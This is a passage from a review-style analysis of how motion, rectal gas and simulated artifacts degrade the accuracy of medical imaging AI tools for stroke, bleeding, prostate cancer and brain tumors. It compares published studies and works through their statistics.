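| AI tool, tumors | 88.3% (617/699) | 85.7% (48/56) |
| Radiology reports, bleeding | 100% (709/709) | 96.3% (52/54) |
| Radiology reports, infarcts | 99.0% (520/525) | 100% (34/34) |
| Radiology reports, tumors | 98.7% (690/699) | 100% (56/56) |

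Only the two drops for bleeding were statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce drops that large. Krag and colleagues suggest that radiologists may be better than the tool at reading scans that contain artifacts, or that the tool may have been trained mostly on cleaner scans.

The drop in specificity means many more false alarms. Only 1.5 percent of the patients had a bleed, so among 1,000 such patients, 15 would have a bleed and 985 would not. The tool would produce about 118 false alarms among those 985 if none of them had moved, and about 328 if all of them had. Even if it found all 15 bleeds, only 11 percent of its flags would be correct without motion and 4 percent with it.

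The specificity estimate for patients who moved is imprecise because it is based on 54 people. Its 95 percent confidence interval, a range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 52.5 to 78.9 percent, or 208 to 468 false alarms per 1,000 patients.

Motion had a much smaller effect on the hospital's total number of false alarms, because most patients kept fairly still. Across all 775 patients, the tool flagged bleeding in 114 and was right about 11. That is 133 false alarms per 1,000 patients, 15 more than if the tool's specificity on scans without motion had applied to everyone.

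In their reports, the radiologists raised only two false alarms about bleeding but missed four of the 12 real bleeds, while the tool missed one. The comparison may favor the radiologists, because the neuroradiologist who set the reference answers could see their reports.

Krag and colleagues also calculated how much of the tool's total error motion could account for. Their measure, the attributable fraction, is

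$$AF=\frac{I_p-I_u}{I_p}$$

where $I_p$ is the error rate among all patients and $I_u$ is the error rate among patients without motion. For bleeding, the tool made 104 errors in 775 patients (13.4 percent) and 85 errors in the 718 without agreed motion (11.8 percent). The attributable fraction is therefore 12 percent. At the lower rate, the 57 patients with motion would have had about 7 errors instead of 19, and the 12 extra errors make up 12 percent of the 104.

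The same calculation gives 3 percent for infarcts and 2 percent for tumors, so preventing all motion would leave most of the tool's errors. But among the patients who moved, about two-thirds of the errors on bleeding were beyond what the normal error rate would produce.

### Whether motion caused the extra errors

The attributable fraction counts every extra error as an effect of motion, but the patients who moved also differed in other ways, most importantly in age. Cerebriu designed the tool for people aged 15 to 75, but the researchers set no upper age limit, and the average patient with motion was older than 75. Older brains contain more microbleeds and deposits of iron and calcium, all of which can look like a fresh bleed. The published comparison of specificity does not adjust for age.

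A rough calculation puts an upper limit on how much age could explain. If ages followed a bell curve with the published averages and spreads, about 31 percent of the patients without motion and 59 percent of those with motion were over 75. If every false bleeding alarm in the group without motion came from a patient over 75, the false-alarm rate in that age group would be about 39 percent, and age alone would produce a rate of 23 percent among the patients who moved. The observed rate was 33 percent, so age doesn't explain the whole difference even under this extreme assumption, although the remaining gap is small enough to be due to chance.

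The looser definition of motion provides another check. When Krag and colleagues counted motion that either reader had noticed, the attributable fraction for bleeding rose from 12 to 21 percent. Working backwards from that figure gives the approximate error rate at each level of agreement:

| Readers who saw motion | Scans | Errors on bleeding | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 584 | 62 | 11% |
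| One | 134 | 23 | 17% |
| Both | 57 | 19 | 33% |

The error rate is higher in scans with more visible motion, as expected if motion causes the errors. Age could produce a similar pattern if older patients also moved more, so this evidence supports a causal effect but doesn't prove it.

A second check gave a weaker result. The researchers treated a repeated sequence as a sign of poor quality, since radiographers usually repeat a sequence that has gone wrong. The tool identified bleeding with 82 percent accuracy in examinations with repeats and 87 percent in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the repeat may have given the tool a good image, so this comparison probably understates the effect of motion.

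Motion probably explains a large part of the extra false bleeding alarms, though the exact share is unknown. The effect is strong, grows with visible motion, and appears in the label that depends on the image type that motion affects most.

The study provides almost no evidence on whether motion makes the tool miss bleeds, because only three patients with agreed motion had one. The tool found two of the bleeds and missed the third, in an 83-year-old man with collections of fluid or blood on both sides of the brain. The confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 9 to 99 percent.

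There is more evidence for infarcts. The tool found 21 of 23 infarcts in patients who had moved and 171 of 193 in the others, so a large loss of sensitivity is unlikely. Its specificity fell by 9 points. The smaller group had only 34 patients, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

Some causes of false infarcts are present whether or not the patient moves. *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* (Jeong, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested a Korean tool that reads DWI. The tool marked lesions in 175 of 363 patients who had temporary stroke symptoms but no infarct. Of its 321 false marks, 128 were susceptibility artifacts where different tissues meet, and another 109 were normal structures that naturally look bright. Krag and colleagues told the people reading their scans to ignore the usual susceptibility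 artifacts on DWI, so these would have been present both in patients who moved and in those who did not, and comparing the two groups cannot reveal the errors they cause.

Jeong and colleagues also tested whether such false marks mislead doctors. With the tool's help, five readers found 91 percent of the infarcts in a set of mostly difficult cases, up from 75 percent, but their specificity fell from 89 to 84 percent. In 19 instances, readers changed a correct "no stroke" to a false alarm after seeing the tool's marks. Artifacts rarely caused these errors. More often, the false mark was in a place where small infarcts are common, such as the internal capsule, a bundle of nerve fibers deep in the brain.

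### Pulsation artifacts in multiple sclerosis

Even if a patient lies still, pulsing blood and fluid can produce false lesions. An earlier study, *AI-based detection of contrast-enhancing MRI lesions in patients with multiple sclerosis* (2023), tested a neural network on 504 routine examinations. The network searched for areas of active inflammation, which look bright after an injection of contrast agent. It found 73 of 164 such lesions and marked 22 false ones. A neuroradiologist reviewed a random half of the false marks. Pulsation artifacts in the temporal lobe were the most common cause, with three cases, followed by blood vessels, meningiomas (tumors of the brain's lining) and cavities left by tumor surgery, with two each.

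Three cases are too few to estimate how often this happens. The network had two safeguards that other tools may lack. It compared the contrast images with FLAIR, where a real lesion should also be bright, and it marked a voxel as a lesion only if the voxel's score reached 0.98. The strict threshold helped keep false marks down to 22 in 504 examinations, but it contributed to the network's 91 missed lesions. These were typically small and faint, and many were in the brainstem or cerebellum, where nearby bone and air cause artifacts. Lesions there are also less common, so the training data may have included too few of them.

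Artifacts cause more trouble when software compares two scans to find new lesions, because an artifact that appears only in the second scan looks like a new lesion. Mastilović, Heinzlef and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of two AI techniques for the detection of new T2/FLAIR lesions*, studied 35 patients with multiple sclerosis, nine of whom had new lesions. The program Pixyl.Neuro.MS flagged all nine, but also 19 of the 26 patients without new lesions. The researchers linked 24 of its 61 false lesions to artifacts. Most of the others came from errors in aligning the two scans or from old lesions that had slowly grown. The paper does not separate motion and pulsation from other artifacts.

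Two radiologists checked the program's marks and filtered out nearly all of these errors. One wrongly reported new lesions in one patient, and the other in none. They took under three minutes per patient on average. They also found far more than the routine reports, which had identified new lesions in only two of the nine patients.

### False bleeding alarms on CT

Computed tomography (CT) combines X-ray measurements from many angles into an image in which fresh blood looks bright. If the head moves between measurements, or if metal absorbs too much of the beam, the measurements become inconsistent and streaks appear in the image. A bright streak can look like blood, so CT models may make the same kind of error as MRI models, although the physics is different.

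Three studies examined what caused false alarms in commercial bleeding detectors. *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (McLouth, Elstrott and colleagues, 2021) found that false positives occurred mostly in scans with significant streaks or motion, but gave no count. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) reviewed scans from 44 British hospitals and found that motion was the largest single cause. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026), a study from Geneva, found that thickening of the membranes around the brain caused 35 false alarms, far more than artifacts did.

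| Study | Scans | False bleeding alarms | Linked to artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| McLouth and colleagues | 814 | 14 | Most (no count) |
| Pettet and colleagues | 1,315 | 69 | 21 (motion only) |
| Pedrini and colleagues | 2,153 | 101 | 16 (all artifacts) |

These counts cannot show how much motion raises the risk of a false alarm, because the studies do not report how many scans with artifacts the tools read correctly. The British audit included 1,203 patients without a bleed. If 7.4 percent of them moved (the lower figure from the Danish MRI study), the 21 false alarms would mean an error rate of about 24 percent with motion and 4 percent without it. If 24.6 percent moved, the rates would be about 7 and 5 percent, and motion would make little difference. The auditors also saw the tool's output before they judged it, and a radiologist looking for the cause of a false alarm may blame visible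 motion even if something else caused it.

In the CT studies, the tools' errors varied little with patients' age. Pettet and colleagues found no link between the two. In Geneva, specificity was 95.9 percent for patients under 50 and 93.8 percent for those aged 70 or over. McLouth and colleagues reported specificity of 100 percent for patients under 40 and 97.4 percent for those over 70. These differences are far smaller than the 21-point drop in the Danish study. However, SWI reveals many old microbleeds and iron deposits that CT does not, so age could matter more for an MRI tool.

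Other CT studies compared scans with and without artifacts and found little difference. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* (Halil, Sitnikov and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,419 scans from a Bulgarian hospital, 101 of which had artifacts. The tool's specificity for infarcts was 98.8 percent with artifacts and 99.9 percent without, or one false alarm in each group. It raised two false bleeding alarms in the whole study, so even if both came from scans with artifacts, the rate was far below the 33 percent in the Danish patients who had moved. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* examined 435 CT scans from a trauma department and likewise found no relevant difference in the subgroup with artifacts.

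The Bulgarian result may partly reflect a tool that rarely flags anything, including artifacts. It missed 82 of 201 infarcts. Its sensitivity was 65 percent with artifacts and 59 percent without them, but only 17 patients with an infarct had artifacts, too few to detect a moderate loss of sensitivity. In most of the affected scans, the artifacts covered only part of the image.

Many studies also remove the worst scans before testing. Halil and colleagues excluded images too poor for a reliable reading, and McLouth and colleagues excluded three head scans that motion or metal had made uninterpretable. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) lists motion among its exclusion criteria, although its full title describes the patients as an "unselected cohort." A hospital that sends every scan to such a tool may therefore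 see more false alarms than expected from the published specificity.

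## Errors in prostate scans distorted by rectal gas

Prostate MRI gives better evidence on missed lesions than the Danish stroke study, which could not show whether motion hides bleeds. Cancer and rectal gas, which distorts DWI, are both common among the men who have prostate scans.

### Why gas affects the area with the most cancers

The rectum lies directly behind the prostate, against a part of the gland called the peripheral zone. About 80 percent of clinically significant prostate cancers (roughly, those above the lowest grade) start there, according to *Prostate MRI cancer detection rate by deep learning-assisted image quality categorization* (Nakai, Froemming and colleagues, 2025). The transition zone, which surrounds the urethra, is farther from rectal gas.

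Radiologists also rely mainly on DWI to score suspicious areas in the peripheral zone. They use a scale called PI-RADS, which runs from 1 to 5. A score of 3 is indeterminate, and a 4 or 5 usually leads to a biopsy. But most DWI uses echo-planar imaging, which misplaces signal wherever gas disturbs the magnetic field. With the standard DWI settings that Hu, Fu and colleagues (2023) used in *Automated deep-learning system in the assessment of MRI-visible prostate cancer*, a frequency error of 100 hertz shifts tissue in the image by about 7 millimeters, nearly the width of the typical benign lesion in their study (7.5 millimeters).

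Piled-up signal can look like a tumor, since tumors are bright on DWI, and signal loss can hide one. Metal hip implants have the same effects, but gas usually causes milder and more gradual distortion, as Long, Nader and colleagues (2026) note in *Let Distortion Guide Restoration (DGR)*.

AI models usually combine DWI with a T2-weighted image, which shows the anatomy in detail and is much less affected by gas. Tang, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Distort* that rectal air disrupts the match between the two images. The detector that Hu and colleagues tested aligns them before it searches for cancer. If the alignment fails, the model combines the anatomy of one piece of tissue with the diffusion signal of another.

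The displacement runs along the phase-encoding direction, so scan settings influence how badly gas affects the prostate. One of the three hospitals in the study by Nakai and colleagues used front-to-back phase encoding in nearly every scan, while the other two used side-to-side. The first hospital supplied 71 of the 141 examinations with severe artifacts but only about a fifth of those without artifacts. The hospitals also prepared patients differently, so phase-encoding direction may not explain the whole difference.

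### How readers grade the distortion

Research groups grade rectal artifacts differently. In *Comparison of the impact of rectal susceptibility artifacts in prostate magnetic resonance imaging* (BMC Medical Imaging, 2025), Wang, Lu and colleagues graded how far the artifact spread through the gland. In *AutoIQ* (2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues assessed only whether the distortion was bad enough to require a new scan.

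| Study | What readers judged | Worst grade |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Effect on diagnosis (5 grades) | Image unusable for diagnosis |
| Wang and colleagues | Spread through the gland (4 grades) | Artifact reaches the transition zone |
| Nakai and colleagues | Share of the prostate obscured (4 grades) | 30 percent or more obscured |
| Sun and colleagues | Whether the scan is acceptable (2 grades) | Scan needs repeating |

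"Severe" means different things in different studies. A scan with a third of the prostate obscured is severe on the scale Nakai and colleagues used, but *Rectal gas-induced susceptibility artefacts on prostate diffusion-weighted MRI with epi read-out* uses the word only for images that are useless for diagnosis.

Readers agree more on some scales than on others. In Sun and colleagues' study, two radiologists gave the same grade to 34 of 35 scans, but they had only two grades to choose from. Readers in Wang and colleagues' study reached a kappa of 0.82, weighted to give partial credit for near misses. Among seven radiologists in Nakai and colleagues' study, kappa was only 0.53.

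The studies used different scales but found similar rates of moderate or severe artifacts. Wang and colleagues found them in 22 percent of patients, and Nakai and colleagues found them in 17 percent of a random sample of 774 scans.

### One detector on two kinds of DWI

Hu and colleagues tested a prototype cancer detector from Siemens on 354 men with suspected prostate cancer. Biopsies showed that 250 of the men's 486 lesions were cancer and 236 were benign. Each man had two DWI scans on the same scanner: a standard scan of the full width of the pelvis, and a "zoomed" scan of only the area around the prostate, which reduces distortion.

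Rectal artifacts increased both false positives and false negatives (missed cancers). After accounting for other features of the lesion and the image, the odds ratio was 5.46 for a false positive (95 percent confidence interval 2.77 to 10.96) and 3.31 for a false negative (1.15 to 9.68). These odds ratios would raise a 20 percent risk of a false positive to 58 percent and a 10 percent risk of a missed cancer to 27 percent. The effect on missed cancers is much less certain because its interval starts just above 1, the value that means no effect.

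*Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Model to Reduce the Interference*, a later paper from the same group about a model trained to resist rectal artifacts, misquotes these results. It gives odds ratios of 1.12 for false positives and 5.46 for false negatives. In the original study, 1.12 was the odds ratio for a lesion's contrast-to-noise ratio, and 5.46 was the odds ratio for false positives.

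The study may underestimate how often gas hides cancers. It included only lesions with definite boundaries on the T2-weighted image, the DWI scan and the ADC map, so it would have excluded any tumor completely hidden by an artifact. Noise and hip implants did not independently increase errors, but few of the men had implants.

The zoomed scans allowed the detector to find far more cancers, but they also produced more false positives.

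| Results per lesion | Standard DWI | Zoomed DWI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found (of 250) | 182 | 230 |
| Sensitivity | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| False positives | 52 | 91 |
| Specificity | 0.76 | 0.61 |

The sensitivity and specificity are the published figures, which differ slightly from what the counts give.

### Why a cleaner image can bring more false alarms

The detector was trained on standard DWI, and both cancers and benign lesions looked more suspicious on the zoomed scans. Cancer typically has a low ADC and stands out clearly from the surrounding tissue. On the zoomed scans, the average ADC of benign lesions fell from 1,028 to 978 millionths of a square millimeter per second, and their median contrast-to-noise ratio rose from 1.6 to 2.1. The ADC of cancers fell too, from 752 to 698. Because the detector's threshold stayed the same, more lesions of both kinds crossed it. Of the 39 additional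 false positives, 35 received a PI-RADS score of 4.

The effect resembles lowering the threshold on an unchanged image, but the detector also became better at telling cancers from benign lesions. Its AUC, measured with a version for models that mark locations, rose from 0.76 to 0.86. At nearly any sensitivity, the detector raised fewer false alarms per patient on zoomed scans. A hospital that switched to zoomed DWI could therefore raise the threshold and keep much of the gain in sensitivity with fewer false alarms. Hu and colleagues suggest training the detector further on zoomed scans.

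The false alarms can also have different causes. In a 77-year-old man, the detector marked a rectal artifact on the standard scan as cancer. In a 71-year-old man, it marked inflammation, which is a real abnormality, as cancer on the zoomed scan.

Per patient, specificity for any cancer rose from 0.83 to 0.89 with the zoomed scans, and sensitivity changed little, from 0.78 to 0.79. Counting per patient hides false marks in men who also have cancer, and the two analyses may correspond to different thresholds.

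Hu and colleagues consider the reduction in rectal artifacts a main reason for the better results, but the average artifact grade barely changed, from 1.6 on standard scans to 1.5 on zoomed ones. The zoomed scans also had a higher signal-to-noise ratio, slightly smaller voxels and a side-to-side phase-encoding direction, so the reduction in artifacts probably explains only part of the improvement.

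In *Diffusion MRI preprocessing affects ADC estimation and automatic PI-RADS v2.1 classification*, Kanakis, Perslev and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off when they cleaned up DWI scans with software and trained a separate model on each version. Full processing, which included distortion correction, raised sensitivity for PI-RADS scores of 4 and 5 from 0.13 to 0.31 and lowered specificity from 0.95 to 0.84. But removing noise alone raised sensitivity to 0.37 and lowered specificity to 0.81, so the distortion correction did not cause the trade-off. The study had only 268 patients, a fifth of them in the test set, and its estimates varied widely.

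### Whether the model or the radiologists lose more

Wang and colleagues compared a deep-learning model with six radiologists on the scans of 1,052 men from two Chinese hospitals, 427 of whom had cancer. The model was trained on 1,500 public scans from three Dutch centers. Two of the radiologists had 5 years of experience, two had 10 and two had 15. Rectal artifacts affected the scans of 405 men, including 152 with cancer.

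The model's AUC fell the most, from 0.77 in men without artifacts to 0.61 in men with them, a drop of 0.16. The AUCs of the two least experienced radiologists fell by 0.09 and 0.07, and those of the other four fell by 0.04 to 0.06. The model did better than the two least experienced radiologists on clean scans but worse than all six on scans with artifacts.

The difference is even clearer when the results are broken down by artifact grade. The radiologist figures in this table average the two readers at each level of experience.

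| AUC | No artifact | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, 5 years | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Radiologists, 10 years | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Radiologists, 15 years | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Model | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

Mild artifacts, which covered less than half of the peripheral zone next to the rectum, had almost no effect on the radiologists' performance but lowered the model's by 0.12. With severe artifacts, the model did little better than guessing. Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the three artifact grades, for the model or for any radiologist. But only 25 men with severe artifacts had cancer, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

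The comparison is imperfect because the men with and without artifacts were different people, and the two hospitals used scanners from different manufacturers. If one hospital had more scans with gas and the model also performed worse on its scanner, the effect of gas would look too large. Tumor size does not explain the result, since the median diameter was about 23 millimeters in both groups. The most experienced radiologists lost only 0.04 on the same scans, which suggests that the cases were not much harder. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the model's loss and theirs, based on a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals. The gap between the model and the least accurate radiologist is less certain.

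The study also does not report whether the model missed more cancers or raised more false alarms, because the AUC combines the two. More false alarms could explain why the model's AUC for transition-zone cancers fell from 0.73 to about 0.60, even though mild and moderate artifacts, by definition, do not reach that zone. If gas next to the peripheral zone produced false marks in healthy men, their scores would rise, and the model would rank them above some men with cancer, including some with transition-zone cancers.

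Poor resolution may affect models in the same way. *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection* reports that a different model lost more accuracy than radiologists' PI-RADS scores did in some groups of low-resolution scans, though both generally became less accurate as scan quality declined.

### How experienced radiologists cope with gas

Nakai and colleagues studied whether gas makes radiologists miss cancers. They searched 34,697 prostate examinations at three hospitals and identified 632 with gas artifacts in men without known prostate cancer. They compared these with artifact-free examinations of men matched for age, blood test results, biopsy history and hospital. They measured the cancer detection rate, the share of all examinations in which the radiologist gave a PI-RADS score of 3 or more and a biopsy then confirmed a clinically significant cancer.

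| Artifact severity | Examinations | Detection rate with gas | Detection rate in matched group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 330 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Moderate | 161 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Severe | 141 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For severe artifacts, the ratio of the two rates was 0.91, with a confidence interval from 0.67 to 1.26, so radiologists could still be finding a third fewer cancers in these scans. The results for the peripheral zone are more concerning. With severe artifacts, the cancer detection rate there was 0.10, compared with 0.16 in the matched group, although chance could explain the difference.

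Severe artifacts did not seem to increase false alarms. Among men who had a biopsy after a PI-RADS score of 3 or more, the share with a significant cancer was about the same whether or not their scans had severe artifacts.

Nakai and colleagues suggest that the other image types helped the radiologists compensate. Under PI-RADS, radiologists should rely on the T2-weighted image when DWI is inadequate. In an 83-year-old man, gas hid a tumor on DWI, but the radiologist gave a score of 5 because of a dark area on the T2-weighted image, and a biopsy confirmed cancer. Gas also rarely obscures most of the prostate. In about four-fifths of the severe cases in one sample, it obscured 30 to 40 percent. Hip implants often obscure more than half, and an earlier study found that moderate to severe implant artifacts cut the detection rate by 74 percent.

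Radiologists identify significant prostate cancer less accurately when image quality is poor. *Prostate imaging scoring systems*, a review, describes a study of 246 patients in which the AUC for significant cancer was 0.79 on scans of optimal quality and 0.66 on the others. The study graded overall image quality, not gas alone.

Nakai and colleagues used deep learning to sort scans by artifact severity, not to detect cancer, so their results cannot show that AI detectors are safe to use on scans with gas. The results suggest that these examinations still contain enough information for radiologists to find most cancers, and that a model might do the same if it learned when to rely less on DWI. But the radiologists had several advantages. Nearly all read more than 100 prostate scans a year, most of the DWI scans were zoomed, and if a patient had more than one DWI scan, the study graded the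 examination by the best one. The radiologists also usually had images taken after a contrast injection. The detectors in the other two studies did not, so if DWI failed, they had only the T2-weighted image.

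## What happens to models as simulated artifacts are made worse

In the Danish stroke study, the patients who moved were also older, so age rather than motion may have caused some of the extra errors. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding a simulated artifact to a copy of a scan, running the model on both versions and comparing the outputs. The anatomy, lesion and scanner are the same in both, so the artifact must have caused any difference. Repeating the test with stronger versions of the artifact shows whether the model gets worse gradually or fails suddenly.

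These tests can also detect small effects, because each patient serves as their own control. In one of the simulations below, 34 patients were enough to confirm that an artifact lowered a model's average Dice score by 0.017.

The main drawback of simulated artifacts is that their severity levels are settings in a computer program, not grades that radiologists gave to real scans. "Level 3" ghosting in a simulation may be milder or worse than what a radiologist would call moderate.

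### Five encoders and seven artifacts

Many recent medical models are built around an encoder, a network that turns a scan into a list of several hundred or more numbers. Developers train the encoder on a large collection of scans, usually without labels, then add a smaller component that uses the numbers for a task such as finding tumors. If an artifact distorts the numbers, it can affect every tool that relies on the encoder.

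Mielcarz and colleagues tested five encoders on scans of 95 patients with diffuse glioma, a type of brain tumor, from six centers in Nigeria. Each patient had four image types: FLAIR, T2-weighted, and T1-weighted with and without contrast agent. They simulated ghosting, k-space spikes, noise, bias fields, blur, changes in contrast, and Gibbs ringing (ripples beside sharp edges, which appear when the outer part of k-space is missing). Using five settings for each artifact, they produced 13,300 corrupted images.

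To compare an encoder's output before and after corruption, they used linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). This measure checks whether patients whose scans had similar numbers before still have similar numbers afterwards. The calculation starts by subtracting the average list of numbers from each patient's list. For every pair of patients $i$ and $j$, it then multiplies their two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The results form a table $K$ for the clean scans and a table $L$ for the corrupted ones, and

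$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

CKA is 1 when the relations between patients are intact and near 0 when almost nothing of them remains. Suppose an encoder represents three patients with the numbers 1, 2 and 3. If an artifact changes these to 2, 1 and 3, CKA falls to 0.25. If it changes them to 4, 5 and 6, CKA stays at 1, because every number shifts by the same amount.

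That second case shows a weakness of the measure: like the AUC, CKA can miss an error that affects all scans equally.

The encoders differed greatly in how well they withstood the artifacts.

| Encoder | Training data | Most stable under | Least stable under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3DINO | 100,000 MRI, CT and PET volumes of many organs | Noise, blur, contrast changes, ghosting, ringing | Spikes, strong bias fields |
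| NeuroVFM | 5.24 million neurological MRI and CT volumes | Blur, contrast changes, ghosting, ringing | Spikes |
| Neuro-SimCLR | 44,958 brain MRI scans | Ghosting, ringing | Noise, bias fields, spikes |
| BrainFM | About 7,800 real brain images, plus synthetic ones | Mild settings | Ghosting, ringing, blur, bias fields |
| BrainIAC | 32,015 brain MRI scans | No clear strength | Spikes, ghosting, ringing |

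3DINO was the most stable overall, and even spikes and strong bias fields changed its output only gradually. BrainIAC was the least stable, with a CKA close to 0 under the three artifacts simulated in k-space.

Neither more training data nor a focus on the brain guaranteed stability. NeuroVFM had about 50 times as many training volumes as 3DINO but was much more sensitive to spikes. BrainIAC and Neuro-SimCLR both learned from tens of thousands of brain scans with the same training method, yet ghosting severely disrupted one and hardly affected the other. They differ in network design and in how they prepare a scan, so the experiment cannot identify the cause. Varied training data may have helped 3DINO, but 3DINO differs from the other encoders in several other ways.

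A second measure, RankMe, estimates how many independent dimensions the encoder's output effectively uses. It usually changed little, even when CKA fell sharply. The artifacts seem to have changed how similar patients' representations were to one another without making them all alike, so a developer who checked only the variety of the encoder's output would have missed the problem.

### How tumor outlines change

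A change in an encoder's output does not necessarily change a diagnosis, so Mielcarz and colleagues ran the same corrupted scans through TumorSynth, a separate model that outlines 17 healthy brain regions and the tumor. They compared each result with TumorSynth's own outlines on the clean scan. Ghosting reduced agreement the most, with the average Dice score falling steadily from 0.79 at the mildest setting to 0.69 at the strongest. Noise had the next largest effect, followed by spikes and then the other four artifacts.

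The score on the clean scan is 1 by definition, so about two-thirds of the drop had already occurred at the mildest setting, which produces ghosts about a tenth as bright as the anatomy. The test included nothing weaker, so it cannot show how much ghosting TumorSynth tolerates.

These scores measure consistency, not accuracy. If TumorSynth missed part of a tumor on the clean scan and found it on the corrupted one, its score would fall. The average also covers 18 regions, only one of which is the tumor, so missing the tumor completely would lower a patient's average by at most 0.056.

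The most harmful artifact also depended on the model. Ghosting hurt TumorSynth most but had little effect on 3DINO, NeuroVFM or Neuro-SimCLR. Spikes greatly changed the output of every encoder except 3DINO but did only moderate damage to TumorSynth's outlines. A developer cannot safely assume that an artifact is harmless to one model just because it had little effect on another.

An earlier stress test, *Simulated MRI Artifacts* (Wang, Noll and colleagues, 2022), did measure accuracy. It tested a U-Net, a common type of segmentation network, trained on the same four image types from 169 patients to outline the whole brain tumor and the swelling around it. The test set contained 34 glioblastomas, which are aggressive tumors, and 44 low-grade gliomas, which are usually fainter. The study compared the network's outlines with reference outlines, so missed or added tissue counted as an error.

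The researchers simulated four scanner artifacts and three mistakes that software can make when preparing images. To imitate motion, they moved the head to ten random positions and replaced parts of the original k-space with data from those positions. Bright tissue outside the brain contributes to motion artifacts, but the public scans had no skull, so the researchers first added an artificial one. This table shows the average Dice scores at the strongest settings, with the FLAIR result given where a problem affected one image type at a time.

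| Problem | Glioblastoma | Low-grade glioma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Motion in FLAIR | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Uneven brightness in all images | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Signal loss near the tumor in all images | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Wrapped-around anatomy in FLAIR | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| FLAIR out of line with the other images | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Another image type in place of FLAIR | 0.49 | 0.15 to 0.22 |
| Skull left in all images | 0.89 | 0.83 |

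Among the scanner artifacts, motion in FLAIR and uneven brightness were the most harmful. The network depended heavily on FLAIR, probably because both the tumor and the swelling look bright there. When the same motion affected any other image type, the Dice score for glioblastomas stayed at or above 0.86. A test that added motion only to T1-weighted images would have made the network look robust to motion.

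Accuracy fell most when the researchers replaced FLAIR with a copy of another image, as if a program had misread its label. This is a data-handling error rather than an imaging artifact. In low-grade gliomas it left almost no overlap with the reference outline, although the paper gives slightly different figures in its table and its text. A radiologist would notice at once that the image was not FLAIR, but the network treated it as FLAIR. Misalignment also reduced accuracy more than motion during the scan did. Its true effect may be smaller than the table shows, because a radiologist who drew the tumor on the shifted FLAIR image would have shifted the outline too.

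The averages hide large differences between patients. Signal loss outside the brain had little effect until its radius reached about 35 millimeters. At 50 millimeters, the average score for glioblastomas had fallen by only 0.06, but the standard deviation had risen from 0.04 to 0.17. A few patients must have lost far more than that average drop, and a hospital that looked only at the average would miss them.

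Uneven brightness badly hurt the U-Net's performance in one study but changed TumorSynth's outlines only slightly in the other. TumorSynth's developers designed it for scans of any contrast, which may explain why it was less affected. The simulations also differed. Mielcarz and colleagues used one smooth field centered on the brain. Wang, Noll and colleagues brightened areas around five random points near the brain's edge, and they suggest that such patches can resemble low-grade tumors. Many hospitals and laboratories correct uneven brightness before running a model on the scan, which would reduce the effect.

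*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller effects in two other segmentation models, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D. The researchers measured the overlap between outlines as a share of the total area the two outlines cover. On clean MRI scans of brain tumors, the overlap was between 0.73 and 0.88, depending on the model and how they had adapted it to the task. Ghosting and bias fields lowered it by only 0.004 to 0.020 on average. Both models build on Segment Anything, a program designed to outline an object that a user has already marked, so they may have had less opportunity to mistake a distant ghost for a tumor.

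How developers adapt a model also affects how fast it gets worse. Across all image types in this benchmark, the average loss was 0.025 with retraining of the whole model and 0.048 with LoRA, a method that uses less compute and trains only a small set of added parameters. LoRA's loss grew from 0.028 at low severity to 0.065 at high severity, so the gap between the two methods was smaller on mildly corrupted images than on badly corrupted ones.

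### Noise, resolution and the size of the lesion

Large brain tumors are relatively easy to find, so drops in performance on them may be a poor guide to performance on small lesions. A simulation of portable MRI gives better evidence about small lesions. Portable scanners use weak magnets, which makes their images noisier and less detailed. In *Simulated diagnostic performance of low-field MRI*, Arnold, Baldassano and colleagues (2021) altered FLAIR images from 3-tesla hospital scanners to imitate those from a 0.064-tesla portable scanner.

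The researchers reduced the resolution to voxels of 1.6 by 1.6 by 5 millimeters, then added blur and noise until the spread of brightness values matched real portable scans of the same patients. As a check, three neuroradiologists rated images from ten people with multiple sclerosis on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (nondiagnostic). Real portable images scored 2.98 on average, simulated ones 3.04 and hospital images 1.27. The readers saw lesions in 87 percent of the real portable images, 82 percent of the simulated ones and 94 percent of the hospital images. The simulated images were close in quality to the real portable ones, though they may have made lesions slightly too hard to see.

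The researchers then trained one set of networks on hospital images and another on simulated portable images to decide whether a single slice contained a lesion. The results therefore show how well a network can learn to find lesions in poor images, not how well a network trained on good images would perform on them.

The poorer images made little difference. The AUC for gliomas was between 0.95 and 0.98 with either kind of image, and for stroke it was 0.94 with both. For multiple sclerosis, where lesions are smaller, it fell from 0.90 to 0.87, a difference that chance could explain.

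The networks found large lesions about equally well in both kinds of images, but they missed more of the lesions that covered 1 to 4 square centimeters of a slice in the portable images. The overall AUC hardly reflected this loss because most lesions in the glioma collections are bigger than this. A round lesion of 4 square centimeters is about 2.3 centimeters wide, far larger than most multiple sclerosis lesions and many infarcts.

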